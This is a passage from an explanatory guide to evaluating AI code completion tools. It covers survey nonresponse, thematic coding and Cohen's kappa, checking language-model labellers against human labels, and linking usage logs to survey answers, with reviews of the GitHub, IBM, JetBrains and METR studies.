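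| Ease of peer review | Extra work fixing junior colleagues' code, but helpful summaries of changes | Does AI-generated code need more review comments, or different ones? |
| Technical expertise | Beginners accepting code that works without learning why | Do junior engineers rely on AI too much? |
| Ownership of work | Faults being easier to find in code one mostly wrote oneself | Do developers still understand the codebase well? |

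The first two factors may explain why people liked a tool that saved them little time. An engineer who no longer has to interrupt a colleague benefits even if the task takes as long as before. The last two could work the other way, with a developer saving time now but struggling later when something breaks in code they never properly understood. Chen and colleagues found little earlier research on these long-term effects.

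Eleven interviews are enough to show that such concerns exist, but not how many of the bank's engineers share them. The researchers chose people by seniority, role and part of the business, and do not mention usage as a criterion, so light users may be underrepresented. Some of the proposed questions also require people to generalize about others. A junior engineer can more easily say whether they recently accepted code they couldn't have explained to a reviewer than judge whether junior engineers rely on AI too much.

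Chen and colleagues considered using acceptance rates as well, but could not obtain them reliably for all engineers. The survey was also anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether the 400 very satisfied engineers accepted many suggestions or hardly any.

### IBM's survey of its own assistant

In *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, Weisz, Kumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of watsonx Code Assistant, a completion and chat tool that over 12,000 IBM developers adopted in 2024. They received 105 responses in May and 564 in July. The July respondents were taking a training course on the assistant that required them to complete the survey. This requirement prevented non-response within the course, but it is unclear how the July respondents, who made up 84% of the total, compared with other users.

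The questionnaire had two parts, each taking 15 to 20 minutes. In May, when the second part was optional, 39% of people did not complete it, so a team should put its essential questions first.

IBM's scales for difficulty, speed and quality ran from −3 to +3, so people could report harm as well as benefit. The average scores were 0.78 for ease, 0.66 for quality and 0.57 for speed. These gains are small and the answers varied widely, so many people must have answered below zero, especially on speed.

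Weisz and colleagues also averaged each respondent's answers to four agree-or-disagree items about writing better code, writing it faster, feeling productive and searching less. They report that 57.4% of respondents felt more effective with the assistant and 42.6% felt less effective. But the second group includes everyone who averaged exactly 3 on the five-point scale, so a person who answered "neither agree nor disagree" four times counts as feeling less effective. The data show only that 42.6% did not report feeling more effective.

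The results provide little information about completion alone. The most common uses were explaining code (71.9% of recent users) and answering general programming questions (68.5%), both mainly chat tasks. The published question about response speed also concerned chat, although one person commented, unprompted, that code suggestions could not keep up with their typing. Because of privacy concerns, the researchers could not see usage data that might have distinguished completion from chat.

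Only 28 respondents had not used the assistant in the previous two weeks. Eleven said it was faster to do the work themselves, nine found its suggestions unhelpful, and seven had done no coding. IBM's full list of reasons, which includes distracting suggestions and reluctance to share code, would work well in a question asking developers why they are switching a tool off. In 2026, the list should also include the option "I use an agent instead".

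### How far silence can move a percentage

Suppose 200 developers use a completion tool, 70 answer a survey, and 57 of those are satisfied. The satisfaction rate among respondents is 57 ÷ 70, or 81%. The rate among all users could be anywhere from 57 ÷ 200, or 28.5%, if none of the 130 who did not answer are satisfied, to (57 + 130) ÷ 200, or 93.5%, if all of them are.

In general, if a fraction r of users respond and a fraction p of those are satisfied, the true rate lies between

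rp and rp + (1 − r)

The distance between the limits is 1 − r, the fraction who didn't answer. Surveying a larger company doesn't narrow the range unless a larger fraction responds. With 140 answers and the same 81% satisfied, the range would be 57% to 87%, and the team could then say that most users were satisfied without assuming anything about those who didn't answer.

The extremes are unlikely, but the calculation gives the team a specific assumption to debate. For half of all 200 users to be satisfied, 43 of the 130 who didn't answer (33%) would have to be satisfied. Anyone who says that most users are satisfied is therefore assuming that at least a third of those who didn't answer are too, which may well be true.

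The British trial has the same problem on a larger scale. Developers activated 1,273 licences, but the main analysis used 424 survey responses. Of the respondents, 58% said they would not want to go back to working without the assistant. If each response came from a different licence holder, the share of all licence holders who felt this way could be anywhere from about 19% to 86%. The Government Digital Service assumed that its respondents were representative of technical staff, but readers cannot check this from the published figures.

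### What reminders, anonymity and usage records can repair

Reminders narrow the range by bringing in more answers, and comparing early answers with late ones gives a clue about the people who still haven't responded. Suppose 36 of the first 40 respondents were satisfied (90%), but only 21 of the 30 who needed a reminder were (70%). If the 130 who never responded resemble the second group, 91 of them are satisfied and the overall rate is 74%. They may be less satisfied than that, since they ignored the reminder as well as the original request. Reminders don't reach people who have left the company or were never on the mailing list.

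Anonymity helps when people might otherwise hide what they think. It may also persuade some nervous users to answer, but it won't help with those who are too busy. Two of IBM's respondents mentioned that using the assistant could be embarrassing, which they might not have admitted under their own names. In a small team, a job title and years of service can identify a person almost as well as a name, so surveys should use broad categories for those questions or leave them out.

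If a survey is fully anonymous, the team can't match answers to usage, but it can still record who responded. IBM collected the course members' email addresses in a separate form after the survey, so it knew who had finished without knowing what they had said. With such a list, a team can remind only those who haven't answered and compare the average usage of respondents with that of everyone else.

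If the two groups differ, the team can weight the answers, as long as respondents report roughly how often they use the tool. For example, if half of the 200 users are heavy users and half are light users, the heavy users' answers should count for half of the weighted result, however many of them responded.

| Group | Users | Answered | Satisfied | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
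| Light users | 100 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 57 | 81% |

Weighting the two halves equally lowers the estimate from 81% to 75%. This corrects for the shortage of light users among the respondents, but not for any difference between the 20 light users who answered and the 80 who didn't, so the limits of 28.5% and 93.5% still apply.

When people drop out between surveys, the results can change even if nobody's habits do. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) had 158 respondents in its first round and 101 in its second, and the share who used the tools daily rose from 57% to 61%. Dropout alone could explain that rise if 69% of daily users and 57% of the others returned for the second round. Tracking individuals shows whether those who stayed changed their habits. The Government Digital Service did not track people between its surveys, and acknowledges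 that this made changes over time hard to assess.

Weighting also fails for any group in which nobody answered. For example, if nobody who switched the tool off replied to the survey, someone will have to talk to a few of those developers.

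## Sorting comments into themes

A team can sort the text from interviews, diaries and open survey questions using thematic coding, as Meta did with its 70 forum comments. Team members read everything, draft labels and write rules for applying them. They then label the comments independently, settle their differences and group the labels into themes. Finally, they look for comments that contradict those themes.

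In their much-cited 2006 paper, *Using thematic analysis in psychology*, Braun and Clarke divided the work into six phases, from getting to know the material to writing it up. They expect analysts to move back and forth between them. The phases don't include having two people label the material independently, a practice some researchers object to.

### Labelling six comments

Braun and Clarke advise reading all the material at least once before labelling any of it. They also recommend creating many labels at first and giving each passage as many as fit, because nobody yet knows what will matter. Here are six invented comments about a completion tool, with draft labels.

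| | Comment | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It writes my test set-up before I've thought about it. Saves me ages." | Routine code faster |
| 2 | "Brilliant for boilerplate, but it keeps making up functions our library doesn't have." | Routine code faster; invented function |
| 3 | "The grey text pops up while I'm still thinking and I lose my thread." | Interrupted thought |
| 4 | "A ten-line suggestion looked fine, passed the tests and was wrong. Finding out why took all morning." | Hidden fault |
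| 5 | "I read the long ones twice now, so I doubt I'm any faster." | Time spent checking |
| 6 | "I've stopped checking the one-liners. They're always right." | Accepted unchecked |

Comment 2 is both positive and negative, so it needs two labels, "routine code faster" and "invented function". It is the team's only report of an invented function and one of its two reports that the tool helps with routine code. Dropping either label would lose one of these pieces of evidence, and replacing both with a single label such as "mixed" would lose both. The six comments therefore have seven labels between them, and the percentages for the labels add up to more than 100%.

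### Writing the codebook

A codebook is a list of labels with instructions for using them. According to *Thematic Analysis with Open-Source Generative AI and Machine Learning* (2024), a finished codebook arranges the labels in a hierarchy and gives a description and examples for each. When several people label the comments, they also need to know when not to apply a label.

| Label | Apply it when the writer | Do not apply it when | Example |
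|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code faster | says the tool speeds up code they already know how to write | the tool helped them find something unfamiliar | Comment 1 |
| Invented function | reports a suggestion that used a function that doesn't exist | the function exists but the suggestion misused it | Comment 2 |
| Hidden fault | accepted a suggestion and found the fault later | they noticed the fault before accepting | Comment 4 |
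| Time spent checking | says that reading suggestions before accepting them takes noticeable time | the time went on repairing accepted code | Comment 5 |

Comment 4 shows why the third column is useful. The developer lost a morning, so one person might add "time spent checking" and another might not. The last rule resolves this disagreement, because the developer lost that time after accepting the suggestion. The first rule would have separated two things that Meta's "discovery" theme combined.

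*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review pull requests written by AI, used this procedure on a larger scale. Two experienced developers separately read a random sample of 100 survey responses and noted recurring ideas. They compared notes, grouped the ideas into shared categories and wrote decision rules. Then they labelled the remaining responses independently and discussed their disagreements. A third person, with more than 20 years in software engineering, decided any cases they could not resolve.

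Some teams supplement their codebook with instructions for applying its labels. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) describes an interview study in which one researcher wrote a detailed guide of this kind. But *Qualitative Data Analysis in Software Engineering* (2024) cautions that rigid rules suit exploratory work less well. For instance, a team interviewing five developers who gave up on a tool may learn more from a loose list of topics that it revises after each interview.

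### Building themes and looking for exceptions

Three of the labels, "invented function", "hidden fault" and "time spent checking", concern suggestions that look better than they are. The team might first group them under the theme "suggestions need checking". It should then reread all the comments to find any that contradict this theme.

Comment 6 doesn't fit the theme. Braun and Clarke warn against leaving out such comments, and they distrust any analysis whose patterns have no exceptions. Here the exception improves the theme. Comments 4 and 5 are about long suggestions and comment 6 is about short ones, so the theme becomes "long suggestions take time to check, even when they look right". Comment 2 doesn't mention length, so the team would have to ask its author before using it as support. Comment 6 is also better evidence of the developer's habits than of the tool's accuracy, since someone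 who has stopped checking one-line suggestions may not notice when they are wrong.

"Routine code faster" can become a second theme. Comment 3 fits neither theme, and Braun and Clarke suggest keeping such material under "miscellaneous" for now.

The revised theme is a claim, whereas a heading such as "accuracy" would only name a subject. Braun and Clarke call the second kind a topic summary in a later article, *Everything changes… well some things do*, and say that analysts often mistake it for a theme. "Accuracy" would include both comments 4 and 6, which report opposite experiences. One of the six factors that Chen and colleagues drew from their interviews at BNY Mellon, frustration and mental effort, likewise covers both less tedium and repeated failed attempts. Topic summaries help organise a report, but readers still have to find out what people said about each topic.

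### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two people who independently decide whether a label such as "time spent checking" applies to each of 100 comments will agree on some of them by chance, especially if the label fits few comments. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond chance.

| | Second person applies it | Second person withholds it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person applies it | 20 | 10 | 30 |
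| First person withholds it | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 comments, or 85%. If each had applied the label at random, but as often as they really did, both would have applied it to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of comments and both would have withheld it from 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 60%, and

kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a convention from 1977, values above about 0.6 are "substantial". With only 100 comments, the margin of error for this pair runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.80, so their true kappa may be below 0.6.

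Kappa can be low even when two people almost always agree. Suppose two people review 100 comments. Both apply a rare label to the same comment, each applies it to three others that the other person leaves unlabelled, and neither applies it to the remaining 93. They agree 94% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.22, because they agreed on just one of the seven comments that either of them labelled. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for one topic, where a model's scores matched those of experts 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20.

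A longer list of labels has the opposite effect, since people rarely choose the same one by chance. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people independently assigned one of 22 labels to each of 88 software engineering papers. They agreed on only 65.9%, yet their kappa was 0.624, almost the same as in the worked example with 85% agreement. A team should therefore report the percentage alongside kappa. If comments can have several labels, it should report both for each label separately, using the labels people chose before discussing their differences.

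### Why some researchers reject agreement scores

Kappa is useful because a count means little if someone else following the same rules would have got a different number. A low score also helps the team find the label whose rule is too vague. If the two people above disagree on 15 comments, reading those 15 will probably show what the rule left out.

Braun and Clarke reject the idea behind the score. In their approach, which they now call reflexive thematic analysis, analysts create themes rather than find them in the data, and their training, values and experience shape the result. A programmer might read comment 3 as a complaint about timing, while a psychologist might read it as a complaint about losing control of one's work, and neither is necessarily wrong. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language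 Models* that, on this view, nobody can judge an analysis by comparing it with another analyst's. They add that even for researchers who believe there is one right answer, agreement doesn't prove that any of the judges is right.

The objection is stronger for some labels than for others. Whether a developer reported an invented function is close to a question of fact, so two careful people should agree. Whether a comment expresses a loss of ownership takes interpretation, and insisting on high agreement may push people towards labels that capture only the obvious. A team evaluating a tool can reasonably calculate kappa for the labels it intends to count, and support broader themes with argument and quotations. Such a team shouldn't call its method reflexive, because Braun and Clarke maintain that the different kinds of thematic analysis can't simply be blended. *Plausible Is Not Enough* avoids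 the confusion by calling its method "codebook-based thematic coding".

### What a theme count means

A theme count measures how often people raised something in this set of comments, and the result depends on whether the analyst counts comments or developers. If one developer complains about slow suggestions in four posts and two others complain once each, the theme has six comments from three developers. Braun and Clarke accept either way of counting as long as the analyst uses the same one throughout.

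Counting comments doesn't show how common an experience is. Fourteen of Meta's 70 comments mentioned faster coding, but the other 56 writers may have noticed the same gain and written about something else. To find out how many developers have had a particular problem, the team has to ask all of them, or a random sample. If nine comments mention invented functions, the team could use the next survey to ask developers whether they have encountered any in the past two weeks.

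A count also doesn't show how serious a problem is. If thirty people dislike the colour of the grey text and one reports that a suggestion contained a working password, the password deserves attention first. Braun and Clarke make the same point with Clarke's study of 26 television talk shows about lesbian and gay parents. Its six main themes each appeared in anywhere from 2 to 22 shows, and Clarke chose them because they helped answer her research question.

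### When new comments add no new themes

Researchers often justify stopping by saying that they reached saturation, meaning that new comments no longer added themes. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), a study of how 131 software professionals use language models, makes this claim because no new kinds of use or difficulty appeared in the final round of analysis. But the researchers had already told ChatGPT to sort the uses into seven categories, and almost any unexpected use could fit into one of them, "General SE [software engineering] Tasks". The researchers also reviewed the answers themselves, which gives the claim some support, but how much depends on how willing they were to depart from their list.

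A run of comments without a new theme can also be due to chance. If 5% of comments mention a certain problem, the chance that 20 randomly chosen comments all leave it out is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It takes about 60 comments to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of people who commented, so even a thousand comments from current users may not show why others switched the tool off.

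Braun and Clarke question whether saturation is a useful concept, because if analysts create themes, another reading of the same comments could always produce a new one. They suggest only that analysts stop refining the analysis when further changes add nothing substantial. A team can avoid the argument by reporting what happened, for example that the last 20 of its 70 comments needed no new label, and who wrote those comments.

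### How well language models apply labels

A company with thousands of comments may want a language model to label them. Four studies from 2026 compared models with people on this kind of work. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* compared a model's labels with those of two people on the same papers. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score interviews with mathematics teachers from 0 to 2 on each of four topics. Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety*, had three models label 116 quotations from online discussions about software work. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had five models and three people label 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system.

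| Study | Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | One of 22 labels per paper | Kappa 0.62 | Kappa 0.64–0.80 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | One of three labels per paper | Kappa 0.68 | Kappa 0.59–0.68 |
| Tang and colleagues | Four scores per interview | Not given | Kappa 0.49–0.61 |
| Alshaikh and colleagues | One of seven labels per quotation | About 95%; kappa not given | Kappa 0.33–0.44 |
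| Liu and colleagues | Any of 72 labels per message | Overlap 0.52 | Overlap 0.30 |

(Overlap is the number of labels both chose for a message divided by the number that either chose.)

The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the models, and newer models would probably do better. But the table does show that results on one set of material don't reliably predict results on another. Results also depend on the instructions. Tang and colleagues' figures come from instructions they improved after studying the model's mistakes. With their first version, kappa was only 0.36 to 0.43. Telling the model to reason step by step raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60 with the improved instructions but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 with the original ones.

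A model may consistently favour one label over another. In Alshaikh and colleagues' study, people labelled four quotations as "sharing negative feedback", while one model, given no examples, applied that label to 21. All three models overused it and underused "expressing concerns". If a team switched from human labelling to such a model between two surveys, it could report a fivefold rise in negative feedback when nothing had changed. The same model's kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.47 over ten runs with identical instructions, so a single run could also mislead.

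Low agreement with people doesn't always mean the model is wrong. Liu and colleagues showed an education expert pairs of label sets without revealing who had produced them. When the expert had a preference, it was for the human set 265 times and the model's 250 times, a difference well within chance. The models' win rates ranged from 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for Claude Opus 4.8.

They also varied by label. In disputes over a label for adapting work to pupils' levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses but only 27% of the models'. For a label about encouraging deeper questions, the expert endorsed 23% of the human uses and 65% of the models'. On some labels the people agreed with one another fairly well, but the expert thought they had all applied the label too narrowly, which supports the warning that agreement doesn't prove a label was applied correctly. Only one expert judged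 the disputes, and another might have sided with the people. The figures for each label also come from few cases, typically about 18.

Models can also propose labels instead of applying existing ones. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025), four evaluators compared human and model labels for 24 extracts from interviews with software engineers, again without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's labels in 58 of 95 choices. Most of that lead came from one evaluator, who chose the model's labels 20 times out of 23, while the other three chose them 38 times out of 72. The evaluators found the models' labels clear but weaker at capturing what people had implied, and thought some of the themes overlapped. A model may therefore be a good source of draft labels for people to merge and correct.

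### Checking a model against human labels

Before relying on a model, a team can test it on comments that people have already labelled.

1. Two people label a random sample independently, record their agreement and settle their differences.
2. The team sets aside most of that sample as a test set and uses the rest to write and improve the model's instructions.
3. It fixes the model version, instructions and settings, then runs the model on the test set several times.
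4. It compares the model with the agreed human labels, one label at a time, counting both wrong uses and missed ones.
5. It lets the model apply only the labels on which it did well enough, and people apply the others.
6. It repeats the test whenever the model, the instructions or the settings change.

The second step matters because a model can do well on the comments used to write its instructions and worse on new ones. Tang and colleagues began their main test only after kappa passed 0.61 on five trial interviews. With the same basic instructions, kappa was 0.49 on the 60 interviews they had held back. Trying many models makes the problem worse. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports testing up to 11 models and four wordings against 100 human-labelled items. The best score among 44 combinations is likely to be partly due to luck, so a team that chooses a winner this way should test it again on new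 comments.

In the third step, the model should quote the words that justify each label. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, required this when models labelled thousands of blog articles and forum threads, so that a person could check any label against the source. They also reported a kappa of 0.75 for agreement between two models on which documents were relevant, with no human labels involved. Agreement between models can't replace the fourth step, because models may share the same mistakes. When all five of Liu and colleagues' models chose a label, people had chosen it only 63% of the time.

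Suppose the test set has 150 comments and the model applies the label "invented function" to 25 of them, 20 correctly, and misses 5 others. Kappa is 0.76. The model then applies the label to 300 of the company's 2,000 comments. If it performs as it did in the test, 240 of those labels (80%) are right, and it has missed 68 (4%) of the other 1,700 comments. The estimated true count is 308, so the model's total of 300 is nearly correct even though it mislabelled about 128 comments. That may be good enough for a chart, but someone who used the labels to find every report of an invented function would miss more than a fifth of them.

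The fifth step follows *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), which recommends using a model's labels only where they match human judgement closely enough. The sixth follows *OLAF* (2025), which also recommends using the same labelled comments each time so that the results are comparable. Baltes and colleagues point out that a commercial model can change while its version name stays the same, so a long-running evaluation should repeat the test from time to time even without a version change.

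Sorting comments with a model isn't worthwhile for a team that has only 70 of them. Two people could label them all in an afternoon, and testing the model properly would take at least as many human-labelled comments.

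## Comparing usage records with what developers say

To check whether the developers who accept the most suggestions are also the ones who find the tool useful, a team has to link each person's survey answers to their usage records. With only an average acceptance rate and an average satisfaction score, the team can't tell whether the two are related.

### Joining the two sources person by person

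The survey should ask in a separate question for consent to link answers to usage records, stating which records the team will use, who will see them and when the team will delete them. Developers who refuse can still answer the rest. Most respondents may agree. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), a study at Microsoft, 885 of the 5,111 product managers invited completed the survey, and 731 of those (83%) let the researchers examine their usage data. The data already included job titles and countries, which shortened the questionnaire. The researchers could also compare how often people said they used AI with how often they actually used it.

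Some developers may refuse to let a team link their survey answers to their usage records. The team can still compare their answers with those of the developers who agreed. If those who refused are less satisfied, the linked data will make the tool look better than it is.

GitHub collects Copilot's usage records under its terms of use. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, acknowledge that this exposes users to security and privacy risks, which GitHub tries to limit by restricting access to the records. An employer has a further problem, because the people who read the results may also decide on promotions. The following procedure hides developers' names from them.

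1. Someone outside the developers' line of management gives each developer a random identifier and keeps the list of names.
2. Each developer's survey link contains the identifier, so the answers arrive without a name.
3. The person with the list replaces the account names in the usage records with the same identifiers, and removes the records of anyone who did not consent.
4. An analyst joins the two files and counts the people who appear in only one of them.
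5. After checking the join, the team deletes the list of names.

The invitation should call this arrangement confidential, not anonymous. In a small department, a developer's editor, programming language and the number of suggestions they accept each day can identify them, just as a job title can.

Usage records should cover the period the survey asks about. If a question concerns the past two weeks, each person's records should cover the two weeks before they answered. GitHub's researchers simplified this in their survey of Copilot users by using the four weeks up to 12 February 2022 for everyone. Answers kept arriving until 6 March, so the records left out the three weeks before the final responses. More than 80% of respondents had answered by 12 February, so this probably made little difference.

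The evaluation team should publish results only for groups above a minimum size, such as ten people. It also has to check how many people are in one group but not in another that overlaps it. Suppose a team of 12 has an average satisfaction of 3.5, and another chart gives 3.6 for the 11 members who write Python. Both groups are large enough, but anyone can calculate that the remaining developer's score is 12 × 3.5 − 11 × 3.6 = 2.4.

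### Laying the results side by side

A table with one row for each group of developers can combine usage records, survey answers and comments. This invented example covers 60 people whose survey answers are linked to their usage records.

| Developers | Acceptance rate | Accepted code kept for ten minutes | Say the tool saves time | Most common theme in comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 who accept often and keep most of it | 36% | 80% | 20 (83%) | Routine code is faster |
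| 21 who accept rarely and keep most of it | 17% | 78% | 15 (71%) | A few suggestions save a long search |
| 15 who accept often and keep little of it | 35% | 45% | 5 (33%) | Long suggestions take time to check |

A team looking only at the acceptance rate would have focused on the 21 developers in the middle row, most of whom are content. The 15 in the last row accept about as many suggestions as the first group but delete or rewrite over half of that code, and only a third of them think they save time. The comments suggest what to fix. The team should choose the cut-offs for "often" and "most" before looking at the survey answers, because trying several will usually produce some pattern.

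A team with an anonymous survey can't build this table. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers accept many suggestions and 60 of the 100 are satisfied. If a developers belong to one group and b to the other, out of N in total, the number who belong to both must lie between

a + b − N and the smaller of a and b

If a of N developers accept many suggestions and b are satisfied, the number who do both lies between a + b − N (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. For example, if 50 of 100 developers accept many suggestions and 60 are satisfied, the range is 10 to 50. If the number is 50, everyone who accepts many suggestions is satisfied, compared with 10 of the other 50 developers. If it is 10, the figures are reversed. The totals are therefore compatible with a strong link between acceptance and satisfaction in either direction. Chen and colleagues had this problem with their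 anonymous survey at BNY Mellon.

Group totals are still useful for tracking changes over time. If acceptance and satisfaction both fall in the week after an update, the update is worth investigating, even though nobody can tell from the totals whether the developers who accepted fewer suggestions are the same ones who became less satisfied.

### What GitHub's survey of Copilot users found

GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were using a free preview of Copilot and had agreed to receive messages. It asked them to rate 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The researchers averaged each person's ratings into a productivity score and compared it with that person's usage.

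The 2022 paper and the later journal version, *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*, both give two counts of the responses. Their introductions mention 2,631, but their descriptions of the method give 2,047 that the researchers could match to usage during the four weeks. The other 584 people probably answered but had no matching records. An appendix to the 2022 paper shows that the main result is based on even fewer people.

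| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Invited | 17,420 |
| Answers mentioned in the introduction | 2,631 |
| Answers matched to usage | 2,047 |
| Matched answers with a productivity score | 1,789 |
| Of those, people who saw at least one suggestion | 1,780 |

The people without scores presumably skipped all 12 statements. The final 1,780 people are about 10% of those invited, all of whom had chosen to join the preview. Ziegler and colleagues found that people who took the survey accepted slightly more suggestions than Copilot users in general.

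Of the usage measures compared, acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the productivity score, at 0.24. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The last column shows the correlation squared.

| Usage measure | Correlation with productivity score | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 | 6% |
| Suggestions mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, out of those shown | 0.23 | 5% |
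| Accepted suggestions per hour | 0.21 | 4% |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 | 3% |
| Suggestions shown per hour | 0.11 | 1% |
| Suggestions mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, out of those accepted | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Suggestions completely unchanged after ten minutes, out of those accepted | 0.00 | 0% |

About 94% of the variation in how productive people felt is unrelated to their acceptance rates. A developer whose acceptance rate was one standard deviation above average scored only about 0.13 points higher on the five-point scale. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 1,780 people the margin of error runs only from about 0.20 to 0.28. But it is too weak to predict how productive an individual developer feels.

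The acceptance rate clearly beats retention only when retention is a fraction of accepted suggestions. As a fraction of suggestions shown, 30-second retention does almost as well, because it includes the acceptance rate:

kept ÷ shown = (accepted ÷ shown) × (kept ÷ accepted)

The first factor is related to perceived productivity, but the second is hardly related at all. One possible reason is that users differed little on the second factor. After 30 seconds, the average user had kept 86% of accepted suggestions mostly unchanged, with a standard deviation of only 8 percentage points. This can't be the whole explanation, since users differed much more in how many suggestions they left completely unchanged for ten minutes, and that measure didn't correlate with the perceived productivity score either.

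Combining usage measures explained only slightly more of the variation in perceived productivity. Adding the number of suggestions shown per hour to the acceptance rate increased the share explained by about a quarter of a percentage point. The study also mentions a combined analysis whose main component "explains 43.2% of the variance". This presumably refers to variation among the usage measures, because such a high figure for perceived productivity would be hard to reconcile with the small gains from adding measures.

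Experience explains part of the correlation between accepting more suggestions and reporting larger gains. Junior developers did both, so pooling them with senior developers strengthens the correlation. Within the six experience groups, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.27, with a weighted average of about 0.19, compared with 0.24 for all developers together.

The study also shows that group averages can mislead. Differences in acceptance rate accounted for 38% of the variation in average perceived productivity between programming languages, but 6% of the variation between individual developers. Averaging over many developers removes most of the individual differences, so a company that compared only its teams' averages could find a strong relationship and wrongly apply it to individuals.

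### Why perceived productivity is not output

The productivity score may measure general approval of Copilot more than any specific benefit. Agreement with each of the 12 statements favours Copilot, and the answers were highly correlated. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* reused these statements and again found high correlations in the answers of 623 respondents, with no clear sign of separate dimensions. Someone who likes a tool may agree that it improves their code, speed and mood without considering each separately. A few statements such as "Copilot's suggestions often slow me down" would help to detect this.

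Even an accurate measure of how productive people feel would not show how much they produce. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 25-person study that found no measurable effect of Copilot on the time tasks took, although participants liked it. They also point out that a developer who accepted 80% of suggestions because of a faulty Tab key would probably be no more productive for it.

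They add that a tool could raise its acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves in turn. If developers accept 30 of 100 suggestions, cutting them in half gives 60 acceptances out of 130 displays, because the second half appears only if the developer accepts the first. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, although developers get the same code.

A team repeating GitHub's comparison would need about 130 developers with both survey answers and usage records to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.24. With 30 developers, an observed correlation of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.55, so even its direction is uncertain. Smaller teams will learn more from interviewing people whose answers and records seem to conflict.

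### What JetBrains found in two years of logs

Sergeyuk and colleagues compared logs with survey answers but could not link the two. They studied about 152 million editor events recorded on 800 devices between October 2022 and October 2024, treating each device as one developer. Half the devices belonged to people who had used JetBrains AI Assistant, which includes completion and chat, at least once a month from April to October 2024. The other half belonged to people who had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who used AI tools and interviewed five of them.

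In this table, the log figures show how much the average monthly count changed from one month to the next.

| Subject | Survey answers | What the logs counted | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82% up, 3% down | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48% up, 10% down | Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| Editing own code | 44% more, 7% less, 50% no change | Deletions, including undo | +102 | +7.6 |
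| Using code from elsewhere | 37% more, 19% less | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Switching context | 26% more, 21% less | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Typing and deletions both grew much faster among AI users than among non-users. AI users typed about six extra characters for every extra deletion, compared with about ten for non-users, so their extra typing doesn't fully explain their extra deletions. Yet half of the survey respondents reported no change in how often they edited their code. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI tools change people's work in ways they often don't notice, and attribute this to the limits of self-assessment.

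The survey answers agree with the logs more than that conclusion implies. Of the 62 respondents, 27 said they edited their code more often, which matches the increase in the logs, and only 4 said less often. The other 31 saw no change, which is also consistent with the logs because an average can rise even if many people's habits stay the same.

The usage logs and the survey covered different people. JetBrains provided the logs without names, while the survey went to a separate panel of volunteers. Only 23 of the 62 respondents used JetBrains AI Assistant, compared with 42 who used ChatGPT and 29 who used Copilot (respondents could name several tools). One interviewee said that AI had saved them from leaving the editor to search the web, but in the logs, AI users returned to the editor window more often. The interviewee may have been an exception.

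The logs and the survey also cover different periods. The logs cover two years for everyone, but the survey asked people about changes since they started using AI, and 22 of the 62 had started within the previous six months.

The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, so the logs can't show that AI caused the extra typing. AI users were more active in the editor anyway and may have had different jobs. The rules for choosing devices could also have made the AI users' trend steeper. AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months, whereas non-users needed only some activity in October 2022 and October 2024. Because the researchers counted months without activity as zero, a non-user who took a month off in summer 2024 lowered the non-users' average, but an AI user who did the same would have been excluded. Sergeyuk and colleagues don't discuss this effect, though they treat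 the difference between the groups only as an association.

Typed characters are also an odd measure of productivity for a tool meant to reduce typing. If completion wrote half of a developer's code and their total output stayed the same, they would type less, and their measured productivity would fall.

### METR's trial of perceived and measured speed

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that compared developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with the measured effect (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task.

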